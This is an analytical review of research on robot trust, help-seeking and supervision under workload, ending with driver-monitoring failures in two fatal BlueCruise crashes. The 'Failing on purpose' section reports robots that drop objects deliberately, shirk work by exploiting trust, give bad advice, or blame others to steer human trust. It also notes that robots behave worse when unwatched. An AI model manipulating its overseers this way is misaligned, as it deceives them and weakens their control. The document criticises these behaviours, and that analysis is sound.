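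The vehicle could vary its speed and its clearance from obstacles, with 20 settings for each. Floyd and colleagues ran it 500 times with each of three simulated operators. A hurried operator usually interrupted if a trip took more than 15 seconds but seldom did so for a collision. A careful one did the reverse, and a balanced one usually interrupted for either. The vehicle never settled on a speed below 3.5 metres per second for the hurried or balanced operators, or on a clearance below 0.4 metres for the careful or balanced ones. It also learned things that a designer would be unlikely to guess, such as that a clearance of 0.9 metres failed with the hurried and balanced operators although 0.8 and 1.0 both worked. The 0.9-metre setting led the vehicle through a narrow gap where it had to slow down.

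But the robot learned slowly. It tried 27 behaviours on average, and 126 in the worst case, before it satisfied the balanced operator. Each behaviour takes at least five commands to reach either threshold, so 27 behaviours take at least 135 commands. Floyd and colleagues concede that a real operator would probably not keep using a robot that misbehaved for so long.

In this work, a behaviour counts as "trustworthy" when the operator lets it continue, however well or badly the robot performs. The robot sometimes settled on a clearance of 0.1 metres for the hurried operator, because this operator hardly minded collisions. Since the method learns what a supervisor will tolerate, it will treat any behaviour as trustworthy if the supervisor isn't watching.

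### Bottles first, wine glass last

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had a robot plan ahead for how its actions would affect trust. A person and a robot arm clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and takes the object. The team scores points for each object:

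| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person takes over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these points, letting the robot try the glass is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 75%. For the can, the chance must be above 67%. Letting it try a bottle risks no points.

The robot plans with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for choosing actions over time when part of the situation is hidden. In this "trust-POMDP", the robot can see which objects remain but not the person's trust, which is represented on a scale from 1 to 7. It keeps a probability for each level of trust and updates these probabilities after every object. It then picks the object that gives the highest expected total reward over the whole task, taking into account how success or failure now would change the person's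 willingness to let it continue later.

This takes two models of the person, which Chen and colleagues fitted to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online. One predicts how trust changes after each outcome. The other predicts whether the person will let the robot continue:

$$b=S(\gamma\theta+\eta),\qquad P(\text{let it continue})=S\big(b\,r^S+(1-b)\,r^F\big)$$

$\theta$ is trust and $b$ is the person's belief that the robot will succeed with this object. The points for success and failure are $r^S$ and $r^F$, the numbers $\gamma$ and $\eta$ differ between objects, and $S$ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose that someone gives the robot a 60% chance with the glass. Their expected score is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9 = −1.8, and the formula gives a 14% probability that they let it continue. If they gave it a 90% chance, the probability would be 86%. For a bottle,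 the same change in belief moves the probability only from 65% to 71%. (The formula is crude. Even someone certain of success would stop the robot from taking a bottle about a quarter of the time.)

The robot should therefore start with the bottles, where low trust does little harm, and use those successes to raise trust before it reaches for the glass. A "myopic" robot that ignores trust reaches for the glass first because it is worth the most, and nervous people stop the robot.

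In an online experiment with 201 participants, 101 worked with the trust-POMDP robot and 100 with the myopic one. The trust-POMDP teams scored significantly higher, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Their human members intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. With a real robot and 20 participants, ten in each group, the difference in scores was 1.5 standard deviations. Nobody in the trust-POMDP group stopped the robot from taking the can, and the group intervened 71% less often on the glass. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger effect to people paying more attention to a real robot than to a video.

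Trust developed similarly in both groups. The myopic robot also succeeded at everything it was allowed to do, and an early success with the glass raised trust a lot. The trust-POMDP robot's advantage came mainly from leaving the valuable objects until people were ready to let it handle them.

The comparison leaves out a robot that has no model of trust and always starts with the least risky object. Such a robot would have handled the objects in nearly the same order. The experiments therefore show that a sensible order works better than a bad one, but not how much the trust estimate adds. The robot also never failed, so any doubt about it was undertrust, and correcting trust always meant building it.

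### Asking instead of trying

Chen and colleagues' robot could choose what to pick up but had no way to ask for help. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied a robot that could. The task was the shelf-picking one, with the same points and almost the same success rates as before, except that the supervisor had nothing else to do. (The version with the moving ball came later.)

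In the first experiment, 39 students each supervised 71 attempts, during which the robot asked for help at random. The researchers dropped six students for reasons such as constantly checking their phones, so the remaining 33 were unusually attentive supervisors. They then fitted a model in which trust is either high or low but not directly observed, using only what the robot did, the type of item, the outcome and whether the supervisor interrupted. The fitting procedure starts from guessed probabilities, uses them to estimate when each person's trust was probably high or low, recalculates the probabilities from those estimates, and repeats until the probabilities settle.

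According to the fitted model, supervisors let the robot try a blocked item 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% when it was low. On clear paths, they almost always let it continue. The model also gives the probability that trust is high after each kind of event:

| Event | If trust was high | If trust was low |
|---|---|---|
| Success, clear path | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Failure, clear path | 0.29 | 0.00 |
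| Success, blocked path | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Failure, blocked path | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Request for help, blocked path | 1.00 | 0.13 |

On these estimates, a robot that has lost its supervisor's trust can't regain it by doing easy jobs. This supports Li and Zhang's worry, since trust may stay low if the robot keeps to easy work. It is also hard to reconcile with the trust that Chen and colleagues' robot gained by handling water bottles. Perhaps easy successes improve a first impression but don't help after a disappointment, or a model with only two levels of trust misses small gains. The figures for low trust are very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.27 on the estimate of 0.64.

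Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help can repair trust because it makes the robot seem cautious. The evidence for this is weak, since the estimate of 0.13 has a standard error of 0.17 and is practically the same as the 0.12 after a failure. There is better evidence that asking on a blocked item does no harm when trust is already high.

They then used the model in a POMDP to calculate when the robot should ask. The answer was never on clear paths, and on blocked ones only when the probability that trust is high is below about 0.73. The same threshold follows from the earlier one-item calculation, in which the supervisor had to let the robot proceed more than 80% of the time for trying to beat asking. With $p$ as the probability of high trust,

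$$0.94\,p+0.43\,(1-p)=0.80\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx0.73$$

So planning ahead seems to have made almost no difference here. The robot asks because the supervisor is too likely to interrupt an attempt.

In the second experiment, 18 participants with usable data worked with this robot and with one that ignored trust and never asked. Each robot handled 20 clear and 20 blocked items. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other, a significant difference. Participants' trust ratings on a 100-point scale averaged 44 before the experiment, 44.9 after they worked with the robot that never asked, and 50.7 after they worked with the trust-aware one.

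Again, the comparison lacks a simpler alternative. The robot that ignored trust never asked about blocked items, because trying one was worth an estimated 1.02 points and asking was worth 1. A robot that asked about every blocked item would have averaged about 76 points on the fitted figures, without estimating anyone's trust.

The arm performed equally well under both policies, but the higher ratings may be partly deserved, because knowing when to ask is part of doing the job well. However, the trust-aware robot stops asking once it is trusted enough, even though it still fails a quarter of its attempts on blocked items. It would therefore become less cautious with a supervisor who had come to trust it for its caution.

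### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues also studied overtrust by simulating a robot that would break the wine glass 90% of the time. They reduced the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3 and allowed the robot to fail deliberately. The best policy was to reach for the can first, as a test. If the person stopped it, trust was already low and the robot could go for the glass, because the person would probably step in again. If the person let it take the can, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles to lower the person's trust, so that they would intervene when it reached for the glass.

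Letting the robot try the glass loses an average of 7.8 points (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8). Dropping three bottles on purpose loses at most 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that the person lets the robot try the glass by about 12 percentage points. With the original penalty of 1 point per bottle, it would have to lower that chance by 38 percentage points. In 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.33 points, compared with −1.67 for a robot that maximized trust. The difference was small, and no human participant worked with a robot that failed on purpose.

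Still, this is clearly manipulation, because the robot can lift the bottle but drops it to change what someone believes. Nobody had to write a rule for when to do this. The behaviour followed from maximizing points once deliberate failure was an available action. Any robot that can predict how its actions affect trust can also choose them for that effect.

Chen and colleagues offer a practical defence, which is that the person and the robot share the goal of keeping the glass unbroken, and their robot arm can't speak. Even when a machine can give warnings, people may ignore them. Tesla told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but drivers whose cars had performed well for thousands of miles could easily disregard this. When trust has grown from experience, it may take further experience to lower it.

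That is a fair point about what works, but the robot fakes the experience in this case. Dropping the bottles makes the person's trust more accurate for the glass but less accurate for bottles. The model can't represent this loss of accuracy because it has only one number for trust, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. They also assume that people won't expect the robot to deceive them. People who discovered the trick would have reason to doubt every later failure, including the real ones.

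The defence also depends on the shared goal. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) works out what happens without one. A person and a robot carry plates to a table over two turns. Each gains a point for every plate on the table and loses points for their own effort, so each would prefer the other to do the carrying. If the person knows how little effort carrying takes the robot, the robot brings all four plates and scores 2.4, while the person scores 4. If the person doesn't know, and trusts that the robot isn't trying to influence them, the robot does better by bringing only one plate. The person then overestimates the robot's effort more than threefold and brings two plates. The robot's score rises to 2.8, the person's falls to 2, and only three plates reach the table. Losey and Sadigh see a good use for this in assistive robots, which might get people to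 do more for themselves. But the person hasn't agreed to that, and a robot could use the same calculation just to avoid work.

A manipulative robot can also be wrong about the person. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scouts 15 sites and advises a person whether to wear heavy protective gear. If the robot assumes that distrustful people do the opposite of what it recommends, its best policy with such a person is to give bad advice, which keeps trust low so that the person will keep doing the opposite. When the simulated person started out distrustful but ignored the advice and used their own judgement, this robot averaged −809 points. A robot with the right assumption had no reason to mislead the person and averaged −711.

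Guo and colleagues removed most of the manipulation by giving the robot a bonus for gaining trust. The bonus hardly reduced performance when trust was high to begin with, but with a distrustful person who really did do the opposite of what the robot advised, the average fell from −768 to −833. The bonus works in this simulation because the robot can gain trust only by being right, so it in effect rewards correct advice.

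With real people, a robot can keep trust in other ways. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimated that after a failed delivery, high trust stayed high with probability 0.88 if the robot denied responsibility and 0.83 if it gave a short explanation. A robot rewarded for keeping that trust would learn to blame someone else. The paper warns that this raises ethical concerns.

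### Telling the supervisor

The simplest alternative to dropping bottles is for the robot to ask the person to take the glass. If the person agrees, the robot can handle the other objects, and asking lowers the score no more than an intervention would, then the team can't score below zero, because nothing gets broken. Deliberate failure averaged −1.33. It looked attractive partly because Chen and colleagues' arm had no honest way to communicate. The arm had no voice, but a warning light would be enough.

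A robot can also state how confident it is. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends reducing overtrust by revealing the conditions under which a robot may fail, and reducing undertrust by demonstrating what it can do. The paper adds that such signals also need to be calibrated. A robot that reports 90% confidence but succeeds 60% of the time creates more overtrust than one that reports nothing.

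*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a study of construction-style tasks, found that trust recovered better after information-gathering mistakes when the robot offered evidence. The paper suggests photographs of the workspace, a confidence score and a way for people to check the result. It also suggests that the robot automatically start asking for confirmation after repeated errors, perhaps after only two. Unlike the threshold of 0.73, this rule depends on the robot's own errors, so it would still apply if the supervisor trusted the robot completely.

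More information doesn't always help. Hussein and colleagues report that greater transparency improved both reliance and performance in some studies, while in others it made people slower and had no significant effect on other measures of performance. They suspect that people differ in how much they can take in while working. They describe a system by Akash and co-authors that adjusts the amount of information to suit the person's estimated trust and workload. It improved both the success and the efficiency of simulated reconnaissance missions.

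Some pretence may be harmless. Roy, Smith and colleagues (2023) propose "performative autonomy", in which a robot acts as if it were less autonomous than it is, to help people keep track of what is going on in settings such as space exploration. A reasonable test is whether the behaviour would still work if the supervisor knew about it. An unnecessary question passes this test because it keeps an astronaut informed even if they know the robot didn't need to ask, but a staged failure doesn't, because a supervisor who knows the robot staged it has no reason to treat it as evidence of incompetence.

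Floyd and colleagues suggest a version of deliberate failure that comes closer to being acceptable. A robot that seems to have its operator's trust would occasionally misbehave as a test, much as a company sends its staff a fake phishing email. If the operator didn't interrupt, the robot would tell them that they were trusting it too much. They haven't tried this, and the misbehaviour would have to be safe even if nobody stopped it. An operator might also notice a mistake but let it go because it was harmless, and the robot would then wrongly call this overtrust.

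## Should a robot act more independently when its supervisor is busy?

Goodrich and colleagues' neglect curves support giving a busy supervisor a more autonomous robot, but they don't show what the robot should do when it reaches a job it often gets wrong. Mangalindan and Srivastava studied that question in the experiment where people tracked a moving ball while supervising the shelf-picking robot.

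### The ball and the shelves

In each trial, participants had to keep the mouse cursor inside the ball for a total of five seconds. Their tracking score was five seconds divided by the time they took, so someone who needed 6.25 seconds scored 80%. A score of at least 75% earned half a point when the ball moved at normal speed and a quarter of a point when it moved slowly.

"Engagement" here means engagement in the ball task. This conflicts with supervising the robot, because a person must look away from the ball to check the robot's grip.

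The data for the model came from eleven first- and second-year college students, none of them in the engineering programme. Each completed 60 trials, half with easy items (a clear path), where the robot had its usual success rate of 96%, and half with hard items (a blocked path), where it had its usual rate of 75%. The robot asked for help at random on 10% of the easy trials and 30% of the hard ones, and the student then steered the arm with a joystick. Students rated their trust on an 11-point scale after every trial.

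### How trust and engagement changed

The model of trust is linear, like Lee and Moray's. Trust after a trial is 92% of trust before it, plus an amount that depends on what happened:

$$T_{t+1}=0.92\,T_t+b$$

| What happened | $b$, easy item | $b$, hard item |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Robot failed | −0.38 | −0.43 |
| Robot asked for help | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Person interrupted | −0.12 | −0.12 |

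Mangalindan and Srivastava conclude that asking for help can repair and increase trust. In their equation, this is true only for people whose trust is fairly low, because 8% of existing trust is lost on every trial and a positive $b$ may not make up for it. A request on a hard item raises trust that is below 6.5 and lowers trust that is above it, so trust of 4 becomes 4.20 and trust of 7 becomes 6.96.

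It is fairer to compare asking with trying the same item. On a hard item that nobody interrupts, trying adds 0.75 × 0.78 − 0.25 × 0.43, or about 0.48, to trust on average, while asking adds 0.52. So asking about a hard item is about as good for trust as trying it. On an easy item, trying adds 0.71 and asking only 0.26, presumably because people expect the robot to manage easy items by itself. This evidence is better than that from the group's single-task study because here the students rated their trust after every trial, but it comes from only eleven people.

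Engagement follows a similar equation:

$$G_{t+1}=0.19\,G_t+c$$

The predicted tracking score is 9.96 times $G$, so engagement is in effect the tracking score divided by ten. Very little engagement carries over from one trial to the next. The added amount $c$ ranges from 7.06 to 7.47 with the slow ball and from 6.38 to 6.72 with the normal one. Whether the robot asked or acted changed $c$ by only about 0.2, or two percentage points of tracking score. In three of the four combinations of ball speed and previous experience, people tracked better when the robot asked. Mangalindan and Srivastava attribute this to the robot standing still after it asks for help, which lets people finish with the ball before they turn to the robot.

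### Try the item or ask?

To decide what to do, the robot needs to predict whether its supervisor will let it continue. For hard items the fitted formula is

$$P(\text{let it continue})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.20\,T+0.40\,G-2.7)}}$$

For easy items the probability is at least 97% whatever the trust and engagement, and the robot should always try them.

The scoring is the same as in the single-task study, so an attempt at a hard item earns 1.25 points on average if the supervisor allows it. Trying is therefore better than asking only if the supervisor is more than 80% likely to allow it. The table shows this comparison for three supervisors.

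| Trust | Engagement | Chance they let it continue | Value of trying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 0.87 | 1.09 | Try |
| 3 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.94 | Ask |
| 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.72 | Ask |

The first and third supervisors trust the robot equally. The robot should try the item when the first is supervising, because that person is absorbed in the ball and probably won't interfere.

This calculation omits the points for tracking and any effect on later trials. Mangalindan and Srivastava included both, using model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first and then plans again. Their robot planned five trials ahead. On hard items, it asked whenever engagement was below 5. Above that, it asked only if trust was below a threshold, which fell as engagement rose.

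The one-trial calculation gives nearly the same policy. The chance of being left alone reaches 80% when $T+2G$ is about 20.4, so one point of engagement counts as much as two points of trust. With engagement of 8, trust has to exceed 4.4, and if engagement is below 5.2, even trust of 10 isn't enough. Looking ahead therefore seems to have added little, as in the single-task study.

This robot acts more independently when its supervisor is busier because the supervisor is less likely to stop it, although the robot is no better at hard items.

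There is also a problem with using the tracking score to measure how busy someone is. Students averaged 89% with the slow ball and 82% with the normal one. The slow ball was easier and presumably left them more attention to spare, yet the model treats the higher score as a sign that they were more absorbed. A low score is ambiguous too. Mangalindan and Srivastava interpret it as a sign that the person is watching the robot, in which case a request is easy to answer. A person who is overwhelmed by the ball would also score badly, and the robot would then give them a second job. (Measures of workload itself, such as pupil size or heart rate, try to separate these cases.)

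### A test with five people

Mangalindan and Srivastava then tested the policy with three women and two men. Each person worked with two robots in random order, one that followed the policy and a "greedy" one that always tried the item. Each robot handled 15 easy and 15 hard items per person. This time the robot inferred people's trust with a particle filter instead of having them report it between trials. The filter keeps many guesses about a person's trust and engagement and gives more weight to those that best predict what the person does.

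The median score was 65.75 with the new policy and 57 with the greedy robot. Most of the five people, though apparently not all, scored higher with the new policy. The five interrupted 16 times in total with the new policy and 23 times with the greedy robot.

This test is too small to show that the policy works. Replacing one success (3 points) with one failure (−4) lowers the score by 7 points, so the gap of 8.75 is only slightly larger than the effect of one failed grab. If chance decides each attempt at the stated success rates, the greedy robot's score would have a standard deviation of about 13 points between runs, even if the supervisor never interrupted. If four of the five people did better with the new policy, a result at least that good would occur 19% of the time by chance if each person were equally likely to do better with either policy.

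The expected benefit was also smaller than the observed one. If all 23 interruptions of the greedy robot were on hard items, people let it continue on 69% of the hard items. A robot that asked about every hard item would then have gained about 2 points per person on collection, plus at most 2.3 from better tracking. That robot, which would have needed no estimate of anyone's trust or engagement, would have been a useful third condition.

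The drop in interruptions is partly automatic, because people can't interrupt an attempt that the robot doesn't make. It also doesn't show that people had less to do, because a person has to use the joystick after a request from the robot, just as they do after an interruption.

### Higher stakes reverse the answer

The policy also depends heavily on the choice of 4 points as the penalty for a failure. If a failure costs $L$ points and the supervisor lets the robot continue with probability $r$, trying a hard item beats asking when

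$$r\,(2.25-0.25L)>1$$

| Cost of a failure | Value of trying if nobody interrupts | Chance of being left alone that makes trying worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | above 0.44 |
| 2 | 1.75 | above 0.57 |
| 4 | 1.25 | above 0.80 |
| 5 | 1.00 | none (a tie at 1.00) |
| 8 | 0.25 | none |

If the penalty for a failure is more than 5 points, the robot should ask about every hard item, even if the supervisor trusts it completely and is too busy to interrupt. The penalty for dropping a tin of beans may well be smaller than that. The penalty for hitting somebody's ladder with an arm is far larger, so the robot should ask even if the person on the ladder is absorbed in their own picking.

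There is a further assumption in the model that matters at least as much. It treats an interruption as unrelated to whether the robot was about to fail, so a supervisor's attention can only get in the way. In reality, someone who watches the arm may see that its grip is bad. Let $d$ be the share of coming failures that the supervisor stops, and $f$ the share of coming successes that they stop by mistake. The value of trying is then

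$$2.25\,(1-f)-0.25L\,(1-d)$$

If $d$ and $f$ are equal, the supervisor interrupts without regard to whether the robot would fail, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Suppose instead, using invented rates, that an attentive supervisor stops 80% of failures and 10% of successes, while a busy one stops 10% of failures and no successes. If a failure loses 8 points, trying is worth about 1.63 points under the attentive supervisor and 0.45 under the busy one, while asking is worth 1 under either. The robot should then try the item when the supervisor is attentive and ask when the supervisor is busy, which is the opposite of the fitted policy.

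At the original penalty of 4, the robot should attempt the task under both of these supervisors, but an attempt is worth more when someone is watching (1.83 points versus 1.35). Whether a supervisor's attention helps or hinders the robot therefore depends on how well people choose when to interrupt, which Mangalindan and Srivastava's model does not include.

### Busy supervisors miss failures

People in the two-task experiment interrupted the robot at a rate of 0.095, compared with 0.173 in an earlier version without the ball. Mangalindan and Srivastava suggest that this is because people were dividing their attention. That explanation is plausible, although the comparison is loose because different people took part in the two versions. It is also a little worrying, because people may have missed some failures they needed to prevent as well as skipping needless interruptions.

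An older experiment separates the two possibilities better. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, sometimes missing them. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the system missed. When monitoring was their only task, people detected the system's failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or varied.

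People missed failures only when they had a second task and the machine's reliability was steady. A robot that fails a steady quarter of its hard items while its supervisor follows a ball comes close to meeting both conditions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, found that both experts and beginners became complacent when manual work competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome this complacency.

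People may also not realize that they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing software agents, participants were often highly confident after missing a defect that gave no outward sign. There was some evidence that a visible failure made them more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the agents were not robots, but if the pattern holds, a supervisor who has just seen a robot drop something may be more likely to catch a hidden mistake with the next item than with the one after.

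Failures that the supervisor misses would also distort the robot's estimate of the supervisor's trust. Mangalindan and Srivastava's trust equation, like Guo and Yang's, counts failures that the supervisor never saw. The particle filter treats each attempt the supervisor allows as evidence of trust or of engagement in the ball, and both make the robot more likely to try the next hard item. The robot could therefore attempt more hard items when the supervisor has stopped checking. Designers of driver-assistance systems usually do the opposite and restrict the system when the driver stops watching the road.

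### What a request costs a busy person

Asking the supervisor still has drawbacks, though they were unusually small in the two-task experiment because the robot lost nothing by waiting and the team got its point every time. Outside the laboratory, a busy person may answer late or badly, and other robots or people may be asking too.

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) examines how workload affects the quality of a person's answers. Software sorts a batch of radar contacts into hostile and harmless, and can refer some of them to a person whose accuracy falls as the number of referrals rises. For each contact, it calculates a referral index, which is the expected loss from its own best guess minus the expected loss from the person's decision at a given load. For any number of referrals, the best contacts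 to refer are those with the highest indices. The software then compares the total expected loss for different numbers of referrals and picks the number with the lowest total.

In one of their illustrations, the penalty is 8 for a false alarm, 12 for a missed threat and 0.5 for each referral. If the software estimates a 40% chance that a contact is hostile, its best guess has an expected penalty of 4.8. Suppose a lightly loaded person errs 10% of the time and a heavily loaded one 40% (these rates are also invented). Referring the contact then has an expected penalty of 1.46 at light load and 4.34 at heavy load, so the benefit of asking shrinks from 3.34 to 0.46. If the software instead estimates a 95% chance that the contact is harmless, its own guess has an expected penalty of only 0.6, and referring the contact even to a lightly loaded person would increase it. In an experiment with human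 participants, choosing referrals this way did significantly better than choosing them without looking at the individual contacts.

When its supervisor is busy, a robot should ask fewer questions and choose them more carefully, but it should still ask about the cases where it is most likely to make a serious mistake.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested selective requests on Spot, a real four-legged robot. Twenty people supervised Spot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking the labels it had given objects in photographs. Each person did three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one in which the robot raised an alert whenever it had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10, and one in which it followed a policy learned from simulated missions. Under the learned policy, the robot tended to ask for help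 when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to get it moving.

| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Workload was highest when the robot never asked for help. Without alerts, people had to keep checking the map to see whether the robot was stuck, and they valued the alerts most when they were busy with the photographs. A robot that reliably asks for help when it needs it can spare a busy supervisor much of this checking. This result is stronger than that of the five-person test, and the learned policy achieved it without estimating trust or measuring how busy anyone was. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the three sessions. The stakes were low,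 though, because the robot's usual problem was getting stuck, which causes delay but leaves a distracted person plenty of time to respond.

Requests become harder to manage when several robots share the same people. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, simulated two delivery robots in a hospital, using 33,079 recorded transport requests. Staff had to load each robot, receive the delivery and sometimes clean the robot afterwards. One dispatch rule tried to minimize lateness and took this work into account, but 46% of the robot missions it chose began when none of the hospital's transporters was idle, compared with 18% when the software chose missions at random. A robot sent because all the people are busy still needs those same people to load it and receive the delivery.

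Siwek and Świetlicka's remedy was to send a robot only when idle staff could serve it. This halved the calls to staff and reduced lateness, mostly because the hospital used its robots less. Average lateness was lowest when people carried everything. The simulation relies on assumed times for loading and cleaning, so a robot that could unload itself might change that ranking.

Requests can also arrive all at once. One Saturday in December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South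 of Market*, from the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), reports that at least three of the cars got in the way of emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), argued that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance.

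Each of those requests may have been sensible on its own. Every car reached the same decision about whether to try or ask because the calculation covered only its own case and left out the other cars in the queue. The cars' own requests had made their supervisors busy, and waiting was not safe either, because a stationary car blocks the road.

A robot working at a shelf or in an orchard can usually leave a hard item, do an easy one, and save its questions until the supervisor is free. Doing the easy item is worth about 2.7 points on the shelf-picking scale if nobody interrupts. Mangalindan and Srivastava's robot had to deal with each item as it came. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest scheduling easy and hard items as future work, and when the supervisor is busy, the order of the work could well matter more than a better estimate of the supervisor's trust.

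## Why do driver-assistance systems restrict themselves when the driver stops watching?

The shelf-picking robot acted more independently when its supervisor was busy, but driver-assistance systems in millions of cars do less when the driver stops watching the road. If a driver using a system such as Ford's BlueCruise looks away for too long, the car warns them and then slows down. Tesla's Autopilot may also withhold steering assistance from a driver who keeps ignoring the road.

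These driver-assistance systems are Level 2, also called partial automation. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver still has to watch the road, notice hazards and automation failures, and take over in time.

### A hazard left to the driver

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in BlueCruise's hands-free mode hit stationary cars at night at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact, and three people in the stationary cars died. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed both crashes partly on drivers relying too much on the automation (*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026).

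Ford had deliberately limited what the car would do by itself. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, doesn't slow down for stationary vehicles, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking operates at those speeds, but Ford told investigators it wouldn't expect current systems to recognize a stationary car confidently enough in such conditions.

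That left the driver as the only dependable safeguard. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it didn't mention the 65 mph limit. A driver whose car had braked smoothly for slower traffic all evening could easily have made the mistake of trusting it to brake for a stopped car.

### From a warning to a stop

BlueCruise monitors its driver in two ways. In hands-required mode, a sensor measures the turning force (torque) of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and the first warning appears if it detects none for 15 seconds. A camera on the steering column also tracks the driver's eyes and head. In hands-free mode, which works only on certain mapped highways and up to 80 mph, the car uses only the camera.

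When the driver looks away from the road, the system responds in stages:

1. After five seconds, a warning appears on the instrument panel. A chime accompanies it unless the driver is already looking at the panel, in which case the chime follows three seconds later.
2. If the driver still doesn't look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a warning that the driver can feel.
3. Finally, the car brakes. It slows to about 6 mph if it can see the lane lines and there is no vehicle ahead, or stops completely if it can't see the lines.

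At the speed of the San Antonio crash, a car covers about 170 metres in the five seconds before the first warning.

Braking is the last stage because it is also dangerous. A car stopped on a highway is the kind of obstacle that the two Fords hit. Unlike an orchard robot, which can hold its arm still while it waits for an answer, a car has to keep driving while it tries to regain its driver's attention.

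Lockout, which Tesla uses, works over a longer period. A driver who repeatedly fails to pay attention loses access to Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. This gives drivers a reason to watch the road on later trips, but it also returns the steering to someone who has just been inattentive. Returning it is probably right for a driver who was texting, since the NTSB cites numerous studies in which people did more things unrelated to driving under partial automation than when driving manually. It could be wrong for someone who is drunk or falling asleep.

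### Looking forward without watching the road

No sensor measures readiness to take over directly. Each one detects something that usually goes with it.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the steering wheel | A hand, or an attached weight, is on the wheel | Where the driver is looking |
| Eye and head position | Which way the driver is facing | A phone in line with the road, drunkenness, daydreaming |
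| Variation in steering | Possible drowsiness | Drowsiness while the car is steering |
| Response to a warning | The driver is awake and can react | Whether the driver has understood the traffic |

In San Antonio, the driver spent four of the last five seconds looking at the navigation screen. He looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The camera recorded all of this, but any forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second timer. The software therefore classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning in those five seconds.

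A driver can easily satisfy this rule while barely watching the road. Someone who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and glanced up for 0.2 seconds would spend 96% of the time looking elsewhere and never hear an alert.

More than five minutes before the crash, the car had twice prompted the same driver to put his hands on the wheel, and both times it detected them within two seconds. Responding to a prompt is much easier than noticing a stopped car without one.

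In the Philadelphia crash, the camera system recorded the driver as looking towards the windshield for all of the last five seconds before impact. A still image showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position with a phone, and the system consistently classified looking at the phone as looking at the road. The driver in the crash had also been drinking, and Ford's camera system is not designed to detect impairment.

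According to KVIA, Ford responded that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which was about how Ford had designed the monitoring.

### What the rules require

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates car safety, has stricter criteria for its top scores. According to the NTSB, the car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds. It must also detect repeated short glances away that add up to 10 seconds within any 30, a count that resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The system must also recognize a phone held near the top of the steering wheel.

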